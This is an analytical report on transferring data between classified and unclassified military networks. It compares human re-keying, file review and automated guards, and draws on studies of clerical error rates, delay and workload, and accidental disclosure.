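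The Army was testing another version, the FORSCOM Guard, which sat between several terminals and a command computer. One operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. The software contained information about what users were likely to be doing, so it could filter more accurately. Landwehr says the guard performed well enough for the Army to test but drew some complaints from users.

Some designers already wanted to do without the operator. NASA planned to put the RAP Guard between a terminal and a computer used for planning space shuttle missions, with no human reviewer. Like the FORSCOM Guard, it would take into account what the user was doing. For example, an editing command usually gets a standard response that reveals very little, but a database query could return important information.

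It makes sense to reserve human review for messages that software cannot recognise as standard responses. A reviewer adds little when checking a standard response, but can catch a secret in an answer whose wording no programmer could have anticipated. Reviewers can also give more attention to the messages that need it if they don't have to check the rest.

### Accurate typing of bad information

Retyping data keeps files from the unclassified network out of the secret system, but it does not make the data accurate. If an intruder on the unclassified network changes a ship's arrival time, a careful clerk will copy the false time exactly. Planners may then trust it more than they should because it appears on the secret system.

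Typed text can also cause harm directly. A clerk might copy a web address that leads to a malicious page, or a spreadsheet formula that changes other figures. A badly written program could treat part of a typed entry as a command. So the claim that re-keying carries no code is strictly true only if the receiving program treats what the clerk types as plain data.

The usual defences are to limit what each field accepts and to check important facts against another source. A quantity field that accepts only digits won't run a command, and a planner can telephone the port about a surprising arrival time. A site can use these checks with manual or automated transfer, so the risk of false data is no reason to prefer a clerk. A clerk might, however, add knowledge of the subject, such as that the ship was still in dock that morning.

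### What a reviewer can't see in a file

When people move whole files, they can review and approve a document without seeing everything in it. Some older operating systems could add classified data to a file as they saved it. Computers store files in fixed-size blocks, and the unused part of a file's last block is called slack space. The Defense Security Service warned that this space could contain random pieces of classified data from the computer's memory, which a reviewer wouldn't see on opening the file.

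Presentations can hide data in simpler ways. The agency instructs reviewers of PowerPoint files to ungroup all the objects on every slide and step through them one at a time. Reviewers must make any invisible object appear by moving it, bringing it forward or changing its colour, or else delete it. They must also check the notes, headers and master slides. Even a simple GIF can contain several frames, and the agency warned that one common picture viewer didn't show them all.

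The agency's solution is to convert files into simpler formats and review them in full. Spreadsheets and databases become plain text, and pictures can be transferred as ordinary image files. Presentations need a review before conversion, because flattening a slide merges its layers and a secret layer can then no longer be removed on its own. The files are then copied onto a new disc or other unused medium, and someone compares the copies with the originals and records what was transferred. In its instructions for Unix computers, the agency says to assume that any unintelligible data is classified.

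Among the permitted formats, the case for human review is strongest for plain text, since a simple editor can show the reviewer almost everything in the file. The case is weaker for pictures, because an insider can hide a message in colour changes too small for any reviewer to notice. The agency accepted that no procedure removes all the risk.

A text file can still contain a program. The agency classes source code and scripts as text, and it allows contractors to transfer source code after review and rebuild the program on the other system. A reviewer looking for secrets could easily miss a harmful instruction in the code. Plain-text-only transfer therefore works well against hidden data, but protecting against malicious code also requires a programmer's review.

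Re-keying mostly avoids transferring hidden data, since a clerk can't type a hidden layer or the contents of slack space. However, the clerk can copy only a little at a time.

### Careless approval

A reviewer can also stop paying attention. The best early evidence comes from SIGMA, a message system that the Defense Department tested at its Pacific headquarters in the Military Message Experiment. SIGMA asked users to confirm any action that might let classified information flow to the wrong place. Landwehr reports that most users confirmed every operation "without understanding or thinking about the implications".

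These users were confirming their own actions in the middle of other work, so a release officer with no stake in the message might do better. Landwehr also doesn't say how many confirmations there were or how many were mistaken. Still, the result is plausible to anyone who has clicked through a long series of warnings. Landwehr was similarly doubtful about asking people to read computer security logs, which were usually too long and boring to check properly.

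Two-person review is the standard reply, and the Defense Department policy that Network Computing described requires it for documents moving between domains. A second reader can catch something the first missed or didn't understand, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. But the benefit depends on the two reading independently. A second reviewer who knows that a trusted colleague has approved a document may only skim it, and the colleague may have been less careful because someone else would check.

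Asking reviewers for fewer approvals might help more. If an automated guard handles the standard position reports, a reviewer who sees six unusual documents a day instead of six hundred routine messages has a better chance of reading each one properly.

Re-keying has a small advantage over review, because a clerk has to look at each character to type it, whereas a reviewer can approve a page without reading it. But a clerk can copy a sentence accurately without considering what it reveals. For example, a tired clerk at the end of a watch could retype a secret sailing date into an unclassified system.

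## How often hand-copied data is wrong

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sends teams to watch how military systems perform in use. In fiscal 2012, the teams assessed 20 exercises and sites, three of them involving units deployed under Central Command, and repeatedly found systems that could not exchange data properly. Operators had mostly found workarounds. DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability* lists manual transcription from one system to another as one of these, "introducing transcription errors". It lists portable media separately and gives malware as the drawback.

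DOT&E doesn't sell guards, so this is better evidence than a vendor's survey that staff retype data and get some of it wrong. It doesn't show how often they make errors, because DOT&E gave no count of entries or errors. Its teams were also looking at interoperability in general, so many of the systems may have been on the same network. Operators tended to attribute these problems to maintenance or design and didn't report them, so a search through incident reports would probably miss most of the errors.

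No public military study appears to have measured how often people make errors in the field when re-keying data between security domains. The nearest substitutes are two Army experiments from the 1970s, in which soldiers typed messages into a single battlefield system, and a much larger body of work on clinical research data. The rates below are for typing or for picking values out of records, so they do not apply to transfers by removable media, which involve no retyping.

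### The Army's experiments

The Army's Tactical Operations System accepted only coded entries. An officer translated each incoming message into codes on a paper form and handed the form to an operator, who typed the codes into the computer. *Evaluation of Man-Computer Input Techniques for Military Information Systems* (Strub, 1971) reports a test in which twelve pairs of soldiers did the same. On average, 13.6% of the entries on the paper forms were wrong. After the operators typed them in, 21.3% were wrong, so typing added 7.7 percentage points.

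This is the closest public figure to a military error rate for re-keying, but it is probably much higher than the rate for a clerk copying a clearly displayed number today. The operators were copying unfamiliar codes from someone else's form, on equipment that is now more than fifty years old, and the computer did not check their entries.

In Strub's main experiment, sixty soldiers from West Point's preparatory school translated the messages themselves, under four different procedures. Among those who worked without a partner, soldiers who typed straight onto the screen got 13.7% of entries wrong, against 17.6% for those who filled in a paper form first and copied from it. The form didn't save any time either. The equivalent in re-keying is the note a clerk writes at one terminal and copies into the other, and a clerk who can see both screens at once is probably better off without it.

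Strub (1975), in *Automated Aids to On-Line Tactical Data Inputting*, gave another 60 soldiers messages from an imaginary battle and told them that accuracy mattered and speed wasn't vital. They still got about 23% of the entries on friendly forces and about 30% of those on the enemy wrong. Most of these errors came from misapplying the coding rules. The soldiers left out required information, filled in spaces that should have stayed blank, or chose the wrong value from a list of permitted ones. Typing errors affected only 2.6% of the friendly entries and 1.6% of the enemy ones. A clerk who copies a number between two matching fields has no coding to do, so the typing figures are the relevant comparison for re-keying.

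### Typing a value and finding it

Clinical researchers have studied copying much more closely, because a trial's result can depend on thousands of values typed in from paper. For *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (2023), Garza, Williams and colleagues searched the medical literature for papers with enough detail to calculate a field error rate. They found 93, published between 1978 and 2008, and pooled the results of 84 after dropping outliers.

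| Method | What people do | Pooled error rate | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | Read through a patient's record, find each value and enter it | 6.57% | 0.70–27.84% |
| Optical scanning | Let software read the paper form | 0.74% | 0.02–3.58% |
| Single entry | One person types from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry | Two people type the same form separately and a third settles any differences | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% |

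Re-keying can resemble either single entry or record abstraction, depending on the source. A clerk who copies a fuel quantity from a labelled box into a matching box is doing single entry. If the clerk must read a long situation report to work out how many trucks a unit has left, the job is much closer to abstraction, which has a pooled error rate more than twenty times as high.

Error rates can differ widely even within one research centre. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, audited four trials of addiction treatment and found 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields. Staff in those trials typed from structured worksheets into a system that checked entries on screen. The centre also audited an epilepsy trial, where staff took the data directly from complicated medical records, and found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or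 428 per 10,000. That rate is about thirty times as high. The epilepsy audit covered only five patients, but published studies also suggest that taking data directly from medical records produces more errors.

Abstraction can be more accurate than that. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 sites. All the abstractors were trained and had written instructions on where in the record to find each item and where to look next if it wasn't there. Other staff repeated a sample of the work throughout the study, and the team rewrote any instruction that had caused confusion. The error rate was 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% counting only fields that contained data. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the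 instructions. Still, a headquarters could easily write a similar guide for re-keying, with the screen, field and unit of measurement for every item.

The difference between 1.04% and 2.57% comes entirely from the choice of denominator. Blank fields are easy to get right, so counting them lowers the measured error rate. In their meta-analysis, Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. They also expect published rates to be too low, since research teams are more likely to report good results than bad ones. The 0.29% for single entry is therefore better treated as the rate for careful people using a good form than as an average for everyone who types.

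### From fields to records

Even a low field error rate can affect a large share of records. If p is the chance that any one field is wrong, the chance that it is right is 1 − p. The chance that n fields are all right is (1 − p)^n, as long as an error in one field doesn't make an error in the next more likely. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each field has a 0.3% chance of error, close to the pooled rate for single entry, and errors are independent, a 100-field message has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.997^100). A ten-field message has a 3% chance. At the 7.7% error rate that Strub's operators added by copying, a ten-field message would have a 55% chance.

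The average number of errors is the number of fields typed (n) times the error rate per field (p). At an error rate of 0.3%, a clerk who re-keys thirty ten-field messages during a watch types 300 fields and makes about one mistake on average.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study in which two clerks separately typed each paper form and software listed every field where they disagreed. The forms covered 6,459 people at four sites in Mali, Senegal and The Gambia and contained almost 5.5 million fields. The share of fields with an error ranged from 0.015% at the best site to 2.12% at the worst, and the share of people with at least one error in their data ranged from about 8% to 44%.

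At the worst site, Dioro in Mali, each person had about 690 fields and the error rate was 2.12%. More than half of the records (56%) had no errors, although the formula predicts at least one in practically every record at that rate. The 22,479 errors were all in 678 people's records, an average of 33 in each. Shaffer and colleagues don't explain why. A clerk who skipped one line and then typed every later answer one box too high would produce this sort of cluster, and so would a clerk who made unusually many mistakes one afternoon.

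For a headquarters, this means the formula probably overstates how many messages contain an error and understates how many errors those messages contain. The average is still n times p, because it doesn't depend on how the errors are spread.

These figures count disagreements between two clerks, either of whom could have been wrong. If both were equally careful, each clerk's error rate was about half the figure given. After a supervisor checked the disagreements against the original forms, Shaffer and colleagues reported a remaining error rate of 0%. That can only mean no disagreements were left, because the software could not have flagged a field that both clerks got wrong in the same way.

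### One wrong digit in a grid reference

A field error rate counts every wrong field once, however wrong it is, so it hides the size of the errors. The military's ten-digit grid references are a good example. Each gives a position inside a square 100 kilometres wide. The first five digits are the distance in metres from the western edge, and the last five are the distance from the southern edge.

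Suppose a supply point's grid reference is 42317 86052. If a clerk types 42318 for the first half, the point moves one metre east, which nobody would notice, but typing 52317 moves it ten kilometres east. Each error changes one digit by one, and an auditor would record either as one wrong field.

Other common slips can be worse. Swapping the first two digits gives 24317, which is 18 kilometres too far west. Typing the two halves in the wrong order moves the point about 62 kilometres and still produces a valid grid reference. In 1971 Strub identified inverted digits in a map coordinate as a critical error that the system's software would probably not detect.

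*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues, 2020) examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms in children. Two clerks at each site typed in counts of worm eggs from paper forms, and 201 of their 28,980 entries (0.69%) were wrong. Correcting the errors hardly changed most of the trials' results.

The exception was in Laos, where one clerk made 51 errors and the other made 28, out of 4,656 entries each. According to the corrected data, the drug had reduced whipworm eggs by 40.5%. The first clerk's data gave 40.2%, and the second clerk's gave 49.0%. The second clerk's result was less accurate despite having fewer errors, presumably because one or two of those errors were in very large counts. (The paper's discussion puts this gap in Tanzania, but its results table shows it in Laos.)

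Fields where errors have worse consequences deserve more effort. *Prevention and Remediation of Human Input Errors in ADP Operations* (Mace, Harrison and Seguin, 1979), a report for the Army on battlefield computers, recommended ranking errors by their consequences before trying to prevent any of them. Grid references, times and quantities would come near the top of most lists, and free-text remarks near the bottom.

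### Kinds of error, and the checks that catch them

Mace and colleagues divided input errors into information that operators leave out and information they enter wrongly. They analysed how the systems operated to work out the likely causes, but did not measure how often each occurred. Four kinds of error matter most for re-keying.

An omission can be a single field, a group of related fields or a whole message. It happens when the typist skips a line, loses a page or assumes the system will fill in the right value by default. Mace and colleagues point out that software can detect a missing field fairly easily when the rest of its group is there, but that a missing group is much harder to detect. An operator with a backlog may also lose or throw away a whole form. A field error rate doesn't count lost forms, because it covers only the data that somebody tried to copy.

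A transposition swaps two neighbouring digits. A wrong-field error puts a correct value in the wrong place, such as a departure time in the box for arrival. Wrong-field errors are more likely when the two systems order their fields differently, as systems from different programs often do.

A stale value was correct when the clerk read it but is now out of date, like the original time of the fuel delivery that was later delayed by six hours.

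There are four common checks. In double entry, two people type the data separately and software compares the results. In a read-back, one person reads the values aloud while another follows on the other screen. A range check is a rule in the receiving system that rejects impossible values. A check digit is an extra character calculated from the others, which the receiving system recalculates. None of them catches everything:

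| Error | Double entry | Read-back | Range check | Check digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Yes, unless both clerks skip it | Yes, if the reader reads from the source | Only if the field is compulsory | Only if the system insists on one |
| Transposition | Nearly always | Usually, if read digit by digit | Only if the result is impossible | Yes, with a good formula |
| Wrong field | Usually, unless the layout misleads both clerks | Usually, if the reader names each field | Only if the fields take different kinds of value | Not if both fields take the same kind of code |
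| Stale value | Only if the second clerk sees a newer version | Only if the reader goes back to the live screen | Rarely | No |

Double entry has the best evidence for reducing errors. Pooled error rates from clinical studies are 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, so double entry seems to remove about half of the errors, although the two figures come mostly from different studies. In Strub's 1971 experiment, soldiers who worked in pairs and compared their answers got 10.3% of entries wrong, compared with 15.7% for those who worked alone. The pairs took about a third longer on each message.

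The pairs still got one entry in ten wrong, probably because most of the mistakes involved the coding rules, which two people with the same instructions can easily misread in the same way. Double entry is much better at catching typing errors, which two people rarely make in the same place.

Read-back takes less work than double entry because nobody has to type the data twice, but it catches fewer errors. Vlaminck and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, call double entry far superior to both reading aloud and checking by eye. Garza and colleagues' meta-analysis cites studies from other fields in which human inspectors had error rates of 16% to 30%. If the person reading aloud works from the copy instead of the original, both people may miss a line that was left out of the copy.

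Range checks take almost no effort once the rules are written, and they stop the most obvious errors, such as a latitude of 95 degrees. In Strub's 1975 experiment, however, more than 80% of the soldiers' errors were of types that the Army's planned checking software would have missed. About a third of those were wrong choices from the list of permitted values, and the rest were spaces that the soldiers wrongly left blank or filled in. Software should miss a smaller share in straight copying, where more of the errors are typing errors, but a range check would still miss 42317 typed as 43217 if both are in range.

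A check digit can catch a copying error such as two swapped digits. One simple method is to multiply the first digit of the grid reference by 1, the second by 2 and so on up to 10, add the results, and divide by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for a remainder of 10. For 42317 86052 the sum is 211, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the sending system would show 42317 86052-2. If the clerk types 43217 by mistake, the sum is 210 and the remainder is 1. This doesn't match the 2 at the end, so the receiving system rejects the entry.

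This method catches any error in a single digit. If the kth digit is off by d, the sum changes by k times d, which is never a multiple of 11 because 11 is prime and both k and d are smaller than 11. The method also catches every swap of two different digits, for much the same reason. It can't catch a stale position, because the check digit is still valid.

Standard grid references have no check digit, so adding one would require changing the software on both systems. A program office willing to pay for that might do better to pay for an automatic path between them. Check digits make more sense for identifiers that already have them.

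### From the clinic to the command post

People mistype for the same reasons in a clinic and in a headquarters, so the clinical error rates for typing should roughly apply to both. But most of the differences in conditions make accurate typing easier in the clinic.

A clinical data clerk usually types from a form that somebody designed to match the screen, and has no convoy waiting for the result. Neither of the Army experiments tested soldiers under real pressure. Mace and colleagues also noted that the Army usually simplified the source documents it used for testing, so even a realistic exercise may be easier than the real task. Hurry probably raises the error rate, both because people type faster and because they skip the check at the end, but none of these studies measured by how much. (The time that retyping itself takes is a separate cost.)

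Clinical staff also tend to know that somebody will check their work. Vlaminck and colleagues had told the laboratory staff who counted the eggs to expect quality control, and thought this might have made them more careful. Nahm and colleagues likewise suspected that expecting an audit improved the data. At most headquarters, a clerk who re-keys messages at night does not expect anyone to check them.

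Stale values are a bigger problem for the military than in clinical work. A ship's arrival time can change twice in a day, while a child's egg count from last March stays the same however long it takes to type in. Clinical audits therefore provide almost no evidence about data that goes out of date. For fast-moving information, stale copies may well outnumber typing errors, and a study that compared each entry only with what the clerk saw at the time would miss the stale ones.

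Military staff have one advantage in catching errors, because they often know what a plausible value looks like. A fuel planner who knows that the unit's tanker holds 2,500 gallons will question a delivery of 25,000. Somebody who has looked at the map all week will notice a supply point on the wrong side of a river. This knowledge works best against large errors, which are often the most harmful, so it may reduce the damage more than it reduces the error rate. It won't help with a grid reference that is wrong by 300 metres. It can also introduce an error when a clerk "corrects" a surprising value that was true.

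A reasonable guess for the error rate when a clerk copies a number between two matching fields is about 0.3% in good conditions and 1% or 2% in poor ones. For values that the clerk has to find in a report and interpret, the rate is more likely to be several percent. The range is wide because the evidence comes from clinics and from soldiers in the 1970s.

A headquarters could replace the guess with its own measurement with fairly little work. Someone with access to both networks would compare a random sample of re-keyed fields with the source. The site would have to save the source as it stood when the clerk read it, so that the auditor could count typing errors and stale values separately. Nahm and colleagues calculated that, with an expected rate of 50 errors per 10,000 fields, a sample of 3,400 fields would be enough to measure a site's rate to within about 20 per 10,000. A clerk who types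 300 fields a watch would type that many in twelve watches.

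## Delay and workload

A clerk can retype a delivery time quickly, but the planner who needs it may wait over an hour. Suppose an unclassified system shows at 02:00 that a fuel convoy will be late. The only clerk on duty with accounts on both networks is busy with earlier messages until 03:10, then takes a minute to type the new time into the secret system and another to check it. The planner learns of the delay 72 minutes after it appeared, and 70 of those minutes were spent waiting for the clerk.

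That item was moving up, so it needed no release review. An item moving down also has to wait for a reviewer, who may be asleep or have a queue of their own. Mistakes add more delay later. If the clerk types the wrong hour, somebody has to notice that the two systems disagree, find out which is right, correct the other and warn anyone who has already used the wrong time.

Delay is the time from when data appears on one network to when someone can use it on the other. Workload is the staff time spent getting it there. They can change independently. A second clerk on the night watch would shorten the convoy planner's wait without reducing the amount of typing. If a clerk typed twice as fast, the typing would take half as long, but the planner would get the data only about thirty seconds sooner.

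### Airlift in the 2003 Iraq war

Wathen, in *The Miracle of Operation Iraqi Freedom Airspace Management*, describes how software replaced manual entry during the invasion of Iraq. Between 19 March and 18 April 2003, 1,801 aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, or nearly one a minute. The Combined Air Operations Center, which ran the air campaign, published an air tasking order that gave aircrews their missions, call signs and controllers.

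A different headquarters, the Tanker Airlift Control Center in Illinois, controlled cargo flights into the region. It worked mainly with unclassified information, whereas most of the air operations centre's work was above the secret level. Early in the war, staff entered the airlift missions into the air tasking order by hand. A software patch later let the tasking order system accept four types of airlift message: multi-leg mission schedules, arrivals, departures and advisories. Wathen called this an improvement but wanted the two systems to exchange everything automatically.

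Wathen blames the typing on incompatible systems and treats classification as a separate problem. Planners at the air operations centre complained that Air Mobility Command, which provided the airlift, was unable and unwilling to work in a classified environment. Its crews were scattered around the world, and getting classified orders to them was difficult. Wathen proposed secure communications for the aircraft, which would not have made the two centres' software compatible. Wathen cites a single interview for both the account of the typing and the complaint about classification, so the distinction depends heavily on one person's memory.

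On an average day, the airspace control order, which told pilots how to stay clear of other aircraft, included 1,200 routes, zones and similar measures and changed about 12 times. If a change arrives every two hours and takes an hour to reach a crew, the crew has the current version only half the time.

When changes came after the cargo aircraft had taken off, the air operations centre had to pass them to Illinois, which relayed them to the crews in flight. Staff distributed other changes by e-mail or on SIPRNet pages, which Wathen presumed many airlift crews could not open. Air Mobility Command also complained that planners sometimes briefed crews on changes as the crews were walking out to fly. The patch did not reduce these delays, because none of them came from entering missions into the order.

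Wathen doesn't say how many airlift missions staff typed or how long it took them, but the case shows that a fairly small piece of software can end a retyping job without merging the two systems. The job was easy to automate because the messages had standard formats and most of the data moved from the unclassified system to the classified one.

### One message on three networks

Route Fifty gave the example of a Navy watch officer who might have to type the same message on three networks, a problem that Joint Forces Command wanted to solve. In 2008, the command demonstrated a shared chat system, the Cross Domain Collaborative Information Environment, which used a trusted gateway between networks of different classification. The officer could type the message once and send it to users on all of them. The system also had a shared whiteboard for drawings and worked with translation software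 for multinational partners.

Captain Timothy Spratto of the command said that triple entry increased the risk of errors and of mishandling classified material. Entering the information once instead of three times would take one-third of the time, saving two-thirds. Spratto also said that two-thirds of the time would be freed for something else, but mistakenly described this as spending one-third less time on entry.

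Suppose an officer handles 60 messages of 600 characters in a 12-hour watch and types 200 characters, or about 40 words, a minute. Each entry takes three minutes, so entering every message once takes three hours and entering every message three times takes nine.

The effect on delay can be much larger. If messages arrive at random and each takes the same time to enter, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the officer starts on a message:

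average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here s is the time the officer spends on each message and u is the share of the watch spent on all messages. With triple entry, s is nine minutes and u is 0.75, so the average wait is 13.5 minutes. With single entry, s is three minutes and u is 0.25, so the average wait is 30 seconds.

| | Three entries | One entry |
|---|---|---|
| Typing time per message | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
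| Typing time per watch (60 messages) | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Average wait (60 messages per watch) | 13.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Average wait (72 messages per watch) | 40.5 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The last row shows that if traffic rises by a fifth and stays there, the wait triples for the officer who types everything three times but hardly changes for the officer who types it once. Retyping may therefore seem tolerable on a quiet night and then cause long delays in a crisis.

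These figures exclude checking. If the officer spends one minute checking each entry, triple entry takes nine hours of typing and three hours of checking, which fills the whole watch. Any interruption would then create a backlog that the officer could clear only by skipping checks. A busy officer would probably skip them, and some of the time saved would later go to correcting errors.

The example also leaves out the time it takes to compose a message. If the officer needs six minutes to work out what to write, a message takes 15 minutes with triple entry and nine with single entry, so single entry cuts typing time by two-thirds but total time by 40%.

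Single entry also reduces errors. If each message has ten fields and the officer gets 0.3% of fields wrong, triple entry produces about 5.4 errors per watch and single entry about 1.8. But with single entry, each error appears on all three networks, so nobody can catch it by comparing the networks.

Even with the gateway, someone must make sure that a message contains nothing classified before it goes to all three networks. An officer who wants to tell top secret users more than unclassified ones still has to write two versions.

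### When the reviewer is unsure

Arnold remarks, based on "anecdotal evidence", that security officers tend to refuse transfers by disc when they are unsure. A cautious officer would have the same reasons to refuse a draft that a clerk planned to retype.

Even without a survey, it is plausible that reviewers err toward blocking data. A reviewer may lose a clearance or a job for releasing a secret, but may never hear again about blocking a harmless fuel table, and the consequences of that refusal fall on whoever needed the table.

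Someone whose transfer isn't approved can remove the doubtful lines and resubmit, ask the author whether the material is really classified, find a more senior official, or give up. If they give up, the data never arrives, but a study that timed only completed transfers would omit these cases. An office could therefore report an average review time of twenty minutes even though its staff had stopped requesting difficult transfers.

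Some refusals are correct. A reviewer who approved everything would be fast but would stop no improper releases, so review times mean little without a count of mistaken releases and mistaken refusals.

### When staff stop waiting

Koelsch wrote that staffs "waste countless hours" on cross-domain transfers, information exchanges and managing data spread over several networks. Staffs also grow disproportionately to cope with the work. Koelsch didn't measure the hours, which include much more than retyping.

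Koelsch wrote that commanders break the rules "in many cases", and gave delay as one of the reasons. Koelsch called this civil disobedience against the cyber leadership and thought the commanders had no reasonable alternative, but hoped they still made some effort to protect the information.

The paper gives no count of violations, names no commander and describes no incident. Koelsch was also arguing for better cross-domain systems, and widespread rule-breaking supports that argument. But an Army colonel had little to gain by accusing fellow commanders of breaking the rules, and the lack of a count is not surprising because people who break such rules are unlikely to report themselves.

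Unapproved transfers can make a slow procedure look safer than it is. Suppose an added approval step prevents two leaks a year but slows transfers so much that staff secretly carry files on their own drives. The official record would show only the approved transfers, and none of those might have leaked anything. The staff who skip the procedure are also likely to have the most urgent data, so the record would understate the harm done by the delay.

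### Newer evidence

The most thorough recent account is *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO interviewed officials from all 11 of the military's combatant commands and found that large operations centres still rely mostly on "swivel chair" processes, in which analysts take data from several systems on several displays and enter or transfer it by hand into another system. GAO attributes this partly to different classification levels and partly to incompatible structures and formats, so not all of this work crosses between security domains.

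Officials from the commands and military departments told GAO that a lack of authority contributes to some of the largest delays in sharing data. A department may have the power to classify data but not to arrange its transfer to a network with a different classification. Its analysts may then have to wait for permission from another organisation, and faster typing would not shorten that wait.

Labels can cause further delay. Once someone has marked data as not releasable to foreign nationals, the label can be hard to change, even if the people involved decide that sharing the data would be in the American interest. Officials told GAO about a secret database that was critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain but carried this label.

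GAO also describes improvements where the Pentagon connected systems. Planners at Central Command used to collect information separately from operations and logistics planners and combine it in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's digital and AI office linked two large data systems, users could immediately see supply problems with a proposed plan. Central Command also reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. It attributed the increase to several improvements in sharing and processing data, so there is no way to tell how much came from ending manual entry.

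In Hawaii, the Army's 25th Infantry Division has been testing a new command system called Next Generation Command and Control. Estrada (2026), in *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push for faster, data-driven*, describes a February exercise in which an observer entered a simulated target on a digital device. The target appeared on a shared map at the command post, leaders verified and approved the mission with a few clicks, and the system sent it to a howitzer crew. Nobody had to retype the data. Estrada, an Army captain in the division, says this greatly reduced time and errors but gives no timings for either method. The problem had been that separate systems couldn't communicate, so the exercise provides little evidence about moving data between classification levels.

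The division had not eliminated the swivel chair between classified and unclassified computers. During the same exercise, its commander, Major General Bartholomees, told reporters that doing so was the key objective. He said that communicating with the other services "takes hours and energy that should be automated", according to Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles in its next-generation* (2026). The division's head of communications, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Brinkman, said the new system still needed an application to separate classified from unclassified data.

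Bartholomees wanted less than four minutes to pass between detecting an enemy's electronic signals and a shell landing on the target. A single three-minute retyping job would use up most of that time.

Automation also gave the soldiers a new task, choosing which data to pass on. The command system could deliver thousands of data objects, but at first the soldiers had to take all of them or none. Between the January and February exercises, the developers built an application that let soldiers select the objects they wanted to pass on. Choosing an item from a list takes much less effort than typing it, but an automatic feed can deliver far more items than anyone would have typed.

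In October, *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were also moving closer to a single-screen data system. A week later, the deputy commander of American forces in the region still called the old ways of connecting with partners "simply no longer sufficient", as quoted in *The Pentagon's IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific* (Williams, 2026).

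None of these accounts gives figures for how long staff spend re-keying data between networks, and DISA gave no times when it replaced disc-burning in its Citadel service. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are useful for fatigue, but a headquarters could measure the delay directly if both systems record when each entry appeared. It would need to compare the two times for a sample of items and list separately the requests that reviewers refused.

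### Which delays automation removes

An approved automatic path removes the wait for a clerk, the need to check each copy by eye, and most of the typing. Staff still have to monitor the path and deal with the messages it rejects. Where a guard has a rule for the data, as with a formatted position report, the path can also remove the wait for a reviewer, because officials made the release decision when they approved the rule.

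A person must still decide on data that no rule covers, but can sometimes do so in advance. Route Fifty's *DIA message system slashes clearance-level red tape* describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) does this with its Multi-Domain Dissemination System. One person prepares a package of documents, a second reviews it, and the system checks it for malware. The package can then go to a lower network as soon as someone needs it. About 200,000 people, mostly in the intelligence community, were connected to the system.

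The agency's method of reviewing documents in advance shortens the delay without removing the review, but it may increase the workload. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 100 documents and soldiers later need 20 of them. The soldiers get those 20 immediately, but the reviewers have spent nearly 17 hours instead of the little over three needed to review only those 20. The extra work may be worthwhile for maps and background reports, which stay useful for weeks. The method doesn't work for an observer's report of an ambush that began two minutes ago, because nobody could have reviewed it beforehand.

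A better system can speed up urgent decisions, for example by showing the reviewer the source, the proposed text and the relevant release rule on one screen. But the reviewer needs time to read them and may have to telephone the author. An organisation that needs such decisions at night still needs someone on the night watch with the authority to make them.

Governments have to decide what they will share with foreign partners before anyone can automate the transfer. In GovCIO Media's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms ‘Not a Technical Problem’*, an official named Phariss says that networks "can only mirror" the agreements between the partners. Combatant command officials gave GAO the example of Australia and Japan. The United States may have a data-sharing agreement with each country, but it can't put both on the same network until they have agreed to share data with each other.

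## Classified information copied out by hand

A clerk who retypes data from a secret system into an unclassified one can release a secret by mistake. Someone with a clearance can also copy secrets onto paper on purpose and walk out with them. An automatic path between the networks can prevent many of the mistakes, but it does little to stop deliberate leaks.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a secret record lists a ship that will arrive on Thursday at 14:00 with ammunition for a particular unit. The port works on an unclassified network and needs to have a crane ready. The clerk leaves out the unit's name, knowing it is secret, but types the arrival time and asks for a crew trained to handle ammunition, without realising that the cargo is secret too. An automated guard with a rule for this kind of message would remove the cargo field every time, whereas the clerk has to remember the rule or look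 it up for each message.

Retyping also tends to lose classification markings. A paragraph in a classified report normally carries a marking that gives its level. When a clerk copies one figure from a secret paragraph into a box on an unclassified form, the form has no place for the marking, so the next person who reads the figure will assume they can forward it. A file carried on a disc at least keeps any markings its author gave it.

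Unmarked copies are also harder to deal with later. Investigators who examined Joe Biden's handwritten notes found pages without classification markings that seemed to include classified material. They wrote, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The Bolton Indictment* (2025), that intelligence agencies find unmarked information more difficult and time-consuming to review. The investigators therefore read all the notes themselves and sent the agencies only 37 excerpts, covering 109 notebook pages. An office that discovered secrets in an unclassified database after years of re-keying would need a similar review, possibly of many thousands of entries.

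Aggregation, where harmless facts combine into a secret one, is harder to spot when several clerks do the typing. One clerk might retype a ship's fuel order on Monday, a second its crane booking on Tuesday, and a third a request for a customs officer on Wednesday. Together the entries could reveal where the ship is going and when, although no clerk saw more than one of them. A guard could also miss this, but a security officer could search a month of the guard's logs for revealing combinations, which is rarely possible with re-keyed entries.

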